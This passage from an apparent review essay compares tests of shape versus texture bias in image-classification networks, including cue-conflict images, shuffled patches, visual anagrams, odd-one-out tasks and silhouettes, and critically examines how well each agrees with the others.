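| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |

Four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur, although for MobileNetV4 the difference is too small to mean much. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the reversal came from the new manipulations. Isolating the effect of matching would require calculating the SDI for the original shuffling and bilateral filtering and comparing those values.

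The new manipulations also differ in how well they preserve small, sharp parts. A grid-distorted photograph of a dog still has a continuous outline, eyes, ears and fur, all in roughly the right order. Blur removes the fur, but it also softens the eyes and the edges of the ears. Burgert and colleagues' own checks found that Gaussian blur damages edge structure more than bilateral filtering does, and Jiang and colleagues found that Gaussian blur reduced gradient correlation to 0.57. A network that relied on small, sharp parts would do worse under blur than under distortion, so the result is compatible with a reliance on local shape.

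Jiang and colleagues use edge similarity and gradient correlation to check that distortion disrupts shape, and the two measures fell to 0.22 and 0.015. But Jiang and colleagues had criticised both measures for dropping sharply after a harmless five-pixel shift, so the low values are weak evidence that the distortion destroyed much shape.

### Does the index measure lost information?

The SDI is vulnerable to overfitting because Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 pictures to choose the combinations that separate the categories and to calculate the reference value of J. With up to 512 numbers for each picture, it is easy to find combinations that separate even meaningless groups. If all 512 were used and the category labels were random, J would be about 1.9 on the pictures used for fitting and about 0.02 on new ones.

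Some of the separation between the real categories is probably also specific to these 800 pictures, so any change that shifts a picture's measurements, even one that a viewer would hardly notice, could raise the SDI. Grid distortion may get a high SDI for modest damage because it moves content around and the measurements depend partly on position. That would make networks look robust to it. The same five-pixel shift would be a good test, because it should leave a sound index near zero. Fitting the combinations on one set of photographs and calculating the SDI on another would also help. Three alternative measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but they would share the weakness if they used the same fitted combinations.

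SDI is measured on pictures 128 pixels wide, which can hold at most 64 cycles across their width. The networks take pictures 224 pixels wide, which can hold 112. Blur removes the finest detail first, and SDI barely reflects this loss. At equal SDI, the blurred pictures may therefore have lost more information useful to a network than the distorted ones.

Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, models, pictures and measurements they used. Their general point that manipulations do unequal damage is convincing even without the index, because Burgert and colleagues' human data show it. The bilateral filter reduced human accuracy by 2 percent, and the 6 by 6 shuffle reduced it by 24 percent. Judged by human accuracy, the claim about local shape rests on comparing a very mild manipulation with a much harsher one.

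The closest match in those data is between the filter and the 3 by 3 shuffle, which lowered people's accuracy by 3.5 percent. Of the 12 models, all but EfficientNet lost more accuracy from the filter than from the shuffle. The differences are mostly small, from 1 point for CLIP to about 10 for ConvMixer, another CNN. They suggest that losing fine texture hurts networks somewhat more than losing global arrangement, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues.

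Human accuracy is an imperfect measure of how badly the pictures were damaged, though. Nearly everyone recognised both kinds of picture, so a difference in damage would barely show in their scores. A scale based on human accuracy also reflects the cues people rely on, so it can show only whether networks depend on a cue more than people do. A stronger experiment would smooth the photographs until people lost about a quarter of their accuracy, then compare the networks' losses from smoothing with those from the 6 by 6 shuffle.

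### Further replies

Kim and colleagues agree with part of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion. On their redesigned images, which show one cue at a time, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. Because the two cues come from different categories, 0.49 does not directly measure preference, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for texture.

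They are more critical of the method, which they tested on groups of ResNet-50s whose training should have strengthened their use of shape, such as training on images with conflicting cues. The method showed either no change or a shift towards texture. The group trained on conflicting cues contained only three models, so the result is fragile. *The Shape of Events* reports something similar for a network trained on stylised photographs, whose accuracy fell with shuffling and rotation much as an ordinary network's did.

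These results could mean that suppression tests are insensitive to shape use. They could also mean that stylised training raises shape bias without making a network depend more on the arrangement of parts. The second explanation is plausible because a stylised photograph keeps many of its local contours, and a network can learn to use those.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, slides for the ICML conference, Kayyam (2026) makes the stronger claim that purely feed-forward CNNs, in which information passes only from input to output, remain texture-biased because of their architecture, and that more data or augmentation won't change this. The accompanying paper, *Position*, compares cue conflict and cue removal on simple, tightly controlled pictures. It reports that standard CNNs favor texture over global shape when the two conflict, and that apparent shape bias usually comes from using local fragments.

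Kayyam agrees with Burgert and colleagues that CNNs use local pieces of objects, but they disagree about whether this counts against a texture bias. Kayyam's claim about architecture is harder to accept. CNNs trained on 940 million images became more accurate on sketches, and their errors became more like those of humans, without a new architecture. This doesn't prove that they learned global shape, but it makes it risky to assume that no training could teach it.

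## The same models on several tests: agreement with cue conflict

Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. disagree about CNNs largely because they altered their photographs in different ways. One way to judge a test is to run it on networks with known cue-conflict results and see whether both tests rank them in the same order. Agreement across a varied collection of networks doesn't prove much, because large, well-trained models tend to do better on almost any unusual picture. A stricter check is to retrain one kind of network to raise its shape bias, then see whether its other shape scores rise too.

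### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Shuffling a photograph turns an object into a jumble. In a visual anagram, rearranging the squares turns one object into another, such as a wolf into an elephant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests networks on 72 such pairs, made from nine animals with a diffusion model, the type of image generator that Geng and colleagues used for hybrids:

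1. Choose two animals and a random rearrangement of a 4 by 4 grid of squares, and start from random noise.
2. At each step, estimate the noise twice: once for the picture as it stands, aiming at a wolf, and once for the rearranged picture, aiming at an elephant.
3. Move the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, add the two estimates, and remove that noise.
4. Cut the finished picture, which is 256 pixels wide, into its 16 squares and rearrange them to get the second animal.

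The generator has to make the squares fit together in both arrangements, so anagrams should contain far fewer false edges than shuffled photographs. The two pictures differ slightly in content when a network receives them, because the researchers cropped each one to its central 224 pixels. The crop removes about 23 percent of the area, and a square that loses its outer strip in one arrangement may be whole in the other.

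The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly, choosing among the nine animals. Random guessing would get one pair in 81, or about 1.2 percent. Suppose two networks each label 72 of the 144 pictures correctly. The first uses only the squares and gives both pictures in a pair the same label, so it gets exactly one picture right in every pair and scores 0. The second gets both pictures right in 36 pairs and neither in the rest, so it scores 50 percent. Responding less to texture might raise a network's shape bias, but would not by itself raise this score.

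### Which networks and layers solve the anagrams

The researchers tested 86 pretrained networks. The highest scores, close to the human average, came from DINOv2 transformers, trained without labels, and from SigLIP and EVA-CLIP transformers, trained on pictures paired with text. A ResNet-50 scored 17 percent.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61% | 6% |
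| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | 75% | 78% |
| ViT-B/14, DINOv2 | 84% | 61% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks are about equally accurate on photographs, yet one solved 17 of the 72 pairs and the other 56. Sampling error is only about five percentage points, too small to explain the gap. The cause is less clear. The anagrams imitate paintings in black on grey, and training on ImageNet includes few such images, while very large collections of captioned images probably contain many. The networks also answered differently, since SigLIP matched pictures to category names and the other network used a classifier trained on photographs. Testing both on ordinary paintings in the same style would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

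The BagNets were a control for the possibility that two adjoining squares might form a telltale detail at the joint, which would let a network identify the animal without using its overall form. All three BagNets scored between 1 and 6 percent, so details up to 33 pixels wide are probably not enough. But the squares are 64 pixels wide, and an ear formed across a joint could easily be too large for a BagNet's window.

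To find out which layers matter, the researchers restricted attention in DINOv2, one block at a time. When each of the 256 image tokens could attend only to tokens at most one or two steps away, the score fell sharply in the middle blocks and much less in the early and late ones. When tokens could attend only to those farther away, the score hardly changed. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant tokens. The researchers conclude that DINOv2 computes the arrangement in its middle layers, through long-range interactions.

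However, the first condition blocks about 95 percent of the picture and the second only about 5 percent, because just 13 tokens lie within two steps of any given token, counting itself. A fairer comparison would limit each token to 13 distant ones. "Long-range" here also begins at three tokens, or 42 pixels, which is less than the width of one anagram square. The experiment supports the claim that relations between separate places matter, but it doesn't show that the network relates the whole animal at once.

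In a second analysis, which also works for CNNs, the researchers compared a network's internal activity for three kinds of image pair: the same squares showing different animals, different squares showing the same animal, and different squares showing different animals. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures with the same squares produced the most similar activity. Just past the middle, activity for pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the end sharing squares made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same squares produced the most similar activity all the way to the last layer.

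### Agreement across large collections of networks

Across the 86 networks, the correlation between the Configural Shape Score and shape bias was 0.64, after the researchers corrected shape bias for how well each network recognises shapes. Each measure therefore accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. If the networks were independent, the true correlation would probably lie between about 0.5 and 0.75, but they aren't, since many are different sizes of the same model.

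The Configural Shape Score predicted several other measures better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the foreground object instead of the background was 0.76, against 0.32. For noise in single frequency bands, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.55. The sign of that last result is puzzling. The researchers describe a positive correlation with channel width, but Subramanian and colleagues found lower shape bias in networks with wider channels. Perhaps the anagram researchers counted a narrow channel as a high score. Large transformers trained on huge datasets probably lead on all these measures, which would produce such correlations even if the measures had little to do with shape.

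Heinert and colleagues found much closer agreement with cue conflict, using a score that needs no style transfer. They used their irregular-cell pictures as texture versions of the photographs and made shape versions with edge-enhancing diffusion. This process spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, over thousands of small steps, until fur and grain fade and the borders remain. Their shape bias compares accuracy on the two versions:

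cue-decomposition shape bias = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

Here Q_S and Q_T are a network's accuracies on the shape and texture versions, and s and t are their averages over all 43 networks. ResNet-101 scored 33 percent on shape and 85 percent on texture. The averages were about 58 and 85 percent, so ResNet-101's score is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.99), or 0.36. Heinert and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as a shape bias, but because the accuracies are divided by the averages, 0.5 only marks the middle of their collection. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.56 although it was more accurate on texture (97 percent) than on shape (84 percent).

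The rank correlation between this score and cue-conflict shape bias was 0.905. Several other figures from the same study make that less impressive:

| Score compared with cue-conflict shape bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shape pictures alone | 0.925 |
| Shape pictures and irregular cells | 0.905 |
| Shape pictures and shuffled squares | 0.268 |
| Shape pictures and shuffled diamonds | −0.296 |

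The texture half adds nothing to the agreement with cue conflict, and the wrong kind of shuffling removes it. Heinert and colleagues chose the irregular cells after comparing these alternatives on the same networks, using measures that included this agreement. The 0.905 is therefore partly a result of selection, and would probably be lower on a new set of networks.

They also made new cue-conflict images by laying the shape version of one photograph over the texture version of another. Across ten variants, the rank correlation with the style-transfer test ranged from −0.41 to 0.49. So two tests that put shape against texture can rank networks quite differently, depending on how strongly the images show each cue.

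### Training on stylised photographs

Adding stylised photographs to the training set is the best-known way to raise a CNN's shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* found that networks trained this way had much higher shape bias but solved few or no extra anagrams. It also found that removing the texture from the background of the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much, without any change to the networks themselves.

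Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, reached a similar conclusion with a test that needs no labels. They took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two disrupted versions of each with the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local pieces of a picture but loses their arrangement. The task is to pick the odd one out, which is always the photograph.

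To find a network's choice, a program compares its final-layer activity for each pair of pictures, measuring the difference as one minus the cosine similarity. It picks the picture with the largest average difference from the other two. If the photograph differs from the two disrupted versions by 0.5 and 0.6, and these differ from each other by 0.3, the averages are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.45, so the program picks the photograph. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Thirty-two people saw the pictures for 0.8 seconds and chose correctly in 85.5 percent of trials.

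On the odd-one-out task, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4 percent. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised photographs scored only 52.6 percent, although it had the highest cue-conflict score of all the networks tested. The two tests agreed no better for the transformers trained on labels. ViT-B had about twice the shape bias of the ordinary ResNet-50 (43 against 21 percent) but scored 54.8 percent on the odd-one-out task, while the smaller ViT-S, with a shape bias of 38 percent, scored 70.9 percent.

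Wen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s to do better on each test. They trained one network on extra stylised photographs and another on disrupted pictures labelled as 1,000 additional classes, so that the second had to tell an owl from a disrupted owl.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on stylised photographs | Odd-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| Stylised photographs added | 52.2% | 73.3% |
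| Disrupted pictures added as new classes | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| Both | 52.2% | 98.7% |

Each kind of training improved performance on its own test and did little for the other. This is good evidence that resisting a change of texture and noticing a change of arrangement are separate abilities in a CNN. The evidence that the third network learned global shape is weaker, because the same synthesis program made its training and test pictures, and the network could have learned to recognise the program's artefacts. Its score of 98.6 percent, far above people's, makes that more likely.

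A transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures also beat people, scoring 93.7 percent. Wen and colleagues found that a small program could still work out each token's position from the activity in this network's late layers. This was much harder in a transformer trained on labels. Any network that keeps track of where things are may therefore do well on the odd-one-out test, whether or not it uses that information to recognise objects.

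### Shape bias and shape-only pictures in nine networks

*The Shape of Events* reports cue-conflict results for nine versions of ResNet-34, along with their accuracy on several sets of pictures that contain only shape. The study concerns event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full pictures, so their recordings consist mostly of edges. A "teacher" network first learned from event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. The researchers then trained "student" networks on the photographs themselves to reproduce the teacher's label probabilities. Some students also learned from the correct labels.

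| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Edge maps | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 73.9% | 23.7% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Teacher trained on photographs | 21.4% | 74.7% | 24.4% | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Teacher trained on greyscale | 25.1% | 74.6% | 25.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| Noise added to photographs | 25.8% | 74.4% | 25.4% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Teacher trained on black and white | 28.4% | 64.8% | 23.5% | 12.1% | 3.2% |
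| Event teacher and correct labels | 37.5% | 69.7% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| Stylised photographs added | 42.8% | 72.2% | 30.8% | 25.8% | 5.4% |
| Event teacher only | 48.7% | 53.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 5.4% |
| Adversarial training | 57.2% | 66.0% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 3.3% |

Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy is 0.35 for silhouettes, 0.07 for edge maps and 0.02 for sketches. With nine networks, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the network with adversarial training. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.67, 0.52 and 0.45.

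Dividing silhouette accuracy by photograph accuracy changes the correlation again. The network that learned only from the event teacher recognises little more than half of all photographs, so its 5.4 percent on silhouettes is better than it looks. Across all nine networks, the rank correlation between this retained accuracy and shape bias is about 0.74. Whether silhouettes agree with cue conflict thus depends partly on how they are scored. All the silhouette scores are very low, perhaps because a program cut out the objects and the networks had to choose among 1,000 labels.

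The network trained with stylised photographs was more than twice as accurate on edge maps as the ordinary network. Since it did about as well on shuffled patches as the ordinary network, stylised training probably teaches a CNN to use contours but not their arrangement. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on maps of the pixels to which such a network is most sensitive. These maps often highlight a single feature, such as an owl's eye, that survives a change of style.

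Networks taught by the event teacher lost more accuracy than ordinary ones on shuffled patches. In a later pair of networks, trained with a stronger recipe, the ordinary one kept 71 percent of its accuracy on a 4 by 4 grid and the event-taught one kept 53 percent. The researchers read this as dependence on large-scale shape. But a network that relies on edges should also lose more accuracy from the false edges at the seams. The ordinary network was also given photographs with blanked-out rectangles throughout its training, while the event-taught one was given them only in the part that used correct labels. Copying the seams onto unshuffled photographs, as Burgert and colleagues did, would help decide between these explanations.

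### When a higher shape bias means less texture

Adversarial training is the clearest case of shape bias rising without improvement on other shape tests. In the table above, it produced the highest shape bias and the lowest accuracy on sketches and edge maps. In the anagram study, stronger adversarial training steadily raised shape bias but left the Configural Shape Score unchanged.

Kim and colleagues found the same split in 32 ResNet-50s, 12 of them adversarially trained. On cue-conflict images, these 12 showed a highly significant shift towards shape compared with the baseline. On the redesigned images, which show one cue at a time, they showed no significant shift and did not recognise either cue better. Networks trained on mixed pictures or distorted textures moved towards shape on both tests. Networks trained on conflicting cues, and those trained to give similar responses to altered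 copies of a picture, moved significantly towards shape only on the redesigned images.

Kim and colleagues take this as support for their images, but they judged each test by whether its results matched their expectations of what each kind of training should do. Their expectation that adversarial training shouldn't affect shape use is debatable, since Zhang and colleagues had concluded that it makes CNNs more shape-biased. The evidence from anagrams, sketches and edge maps is more persuasive because the researchers who gathered it did not start from this expectation.

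Adversarial training probably makes a network ignore faint patterns, which include much of the texture in a cue-conflict image. Giving fewer texture answers is enough to raise the network's shape bias. Damaging a network can also raise it. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on photographs fell while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On the redesigned images, the networks became worse at recognizing both shape and texture, so the rise in shape bias probably does not mean that they had become better at seeing shape.

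Shape bias and resistance to corrupted pictures do not always go together either. Heinert and colleagues report that Mummadi and colleagues (2021), who trained CNNs with edge maps and stylised images, found the two to be partly independent. Heinert and colleagues found something similar across their own 43 networks. The rank correlation with accuracy on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded pictures was 0.793 for cue-conflict shape bias and 0.951 for a score that measures how well a network can use either cue when the other is missing. That score averages accuracy on the shape and texture versions and divides by accuracy on the originals.

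Shape recognition can also improve while shape preference hardly changes. In *The Shape of Events*, a student whose teacher had learned from edge maps recognised sketches about as well as the event-taught student (27.9 against 28.1 percent). But the edge-taught student's shape bias was 27.0 percent, closer to the ordinary network's 21.2 percent than to the event-taught student's 37.5 percent.

### Shape in the inner layers

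Some tests disagree because they measure different parts of a network. The cue-conflict test uses the final label. Hermann and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on a CNN's inner activity can recover the shape category of a conflict image even when the network's label follows the texture. For such a network, a low shape bias reflects how the last step weighs the information, and a test of inner activity could give a different result on the same images.

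*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* uses the original conflict images in a test adapted from one used with children. A program compares an anchor image with two others, one that shares only its shape and one that shares only its texture. The network's choice is the image whose activity in the second-to-last layer is more similar to the anchor's. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape 2 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent when Geirhos and colleagues used its labels.

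This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, but both results can be true if texture accounts for most of the models' internal activity and shape for a small part. A trained classifier can pick out the small part, but a similarity measure combines all the activity, so it mostly reflects texture.

In the similarity test, every model chose shape more often than texture once the background texture was removed, but a ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a strong shape preference. An untrained network hasn't learned any object categories, so part of its preference must come from overlap between two figures in the same position. The shape preference remained when the researchers moved the figures to random positions, so overlap doesn't fully explain it. A similarity test still needs an untrained network as a baseline, and the odd-one-out test of Wen and colleagues would benefit from one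 too.

### How each test compares with cue conflict

| Test | Agreement with cue conflict | Evidence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Mixed | Rank correlation of 0.35 across the nine networks in *The Shape of Events*, or 0.74 on retained accuracy. Kim and colleagues found no link by category. | Conflict images keep the contours inside the object, and silhouettes remove them. |
| Sketches and edge maps | Mixed | Kim and colleagues found a link with edge maps by category. Across the nine networks there was almost none. | Adversarial training raises shape bias and lowers accuracy on contours. |
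| Texture pictures alone | Untested | The four original CNNs recognised nearly all the texture pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. | The researchers had selected pictures that all four networks could name, so the scores barely vary. |
| Smoothed photographs and irregular cells | Agrees | Rank correlation of 0.905 across 43 networks, from Heinert and colleagues. | Accuracy on the shape pictures produces the agreement, and the choice of cells favoured it. |
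| Shuffled squares | Disagrees | The correlation falls to 0.268 when squares replace the cells. Stylised training raises shape bias without a steeper loss from shuffling. | Networks differ in how well they tolerate seams. |
| One cue removed at a time | Disagrees for CNNs | Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs lose more without local shape than without fine texture. | A network can prefer one cue and still need the other, and the manipulations do unequal damage. |
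| Frequency hybrids | Untested | Borji compared models on hybrids only. | Both halves of a hybrid contain shape, so no clear prediction follows. |
| Noise in one frequency band | Partly agrees | Channel width explained 29 percent of the variation in shape bias for Subramanian and colleagues. | Large, varied training sets may affect both. |
| Visual anagrams | Partly agrees | Correlation of 0.64 across 86 networks, but little or no gain from stylised or adversarial training, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. | Anagrams require the arrangement of parts, while local contours can be enough for a shape answer on conflict images. |
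| Odd one out among disrupted pictures | Disagrees | The network with the highest cue-conflict score fell below an ordinary ResNet-50, as Wen and colleagues found. | The test measures sensitivity to layout in the last layer, without using labels. |
| Redesigned pictures of one cue | Partly agrees | Same direction for two of five kinds of training, from Kim and colleagues. | Shape bias can rise because a network recognises less texture. |
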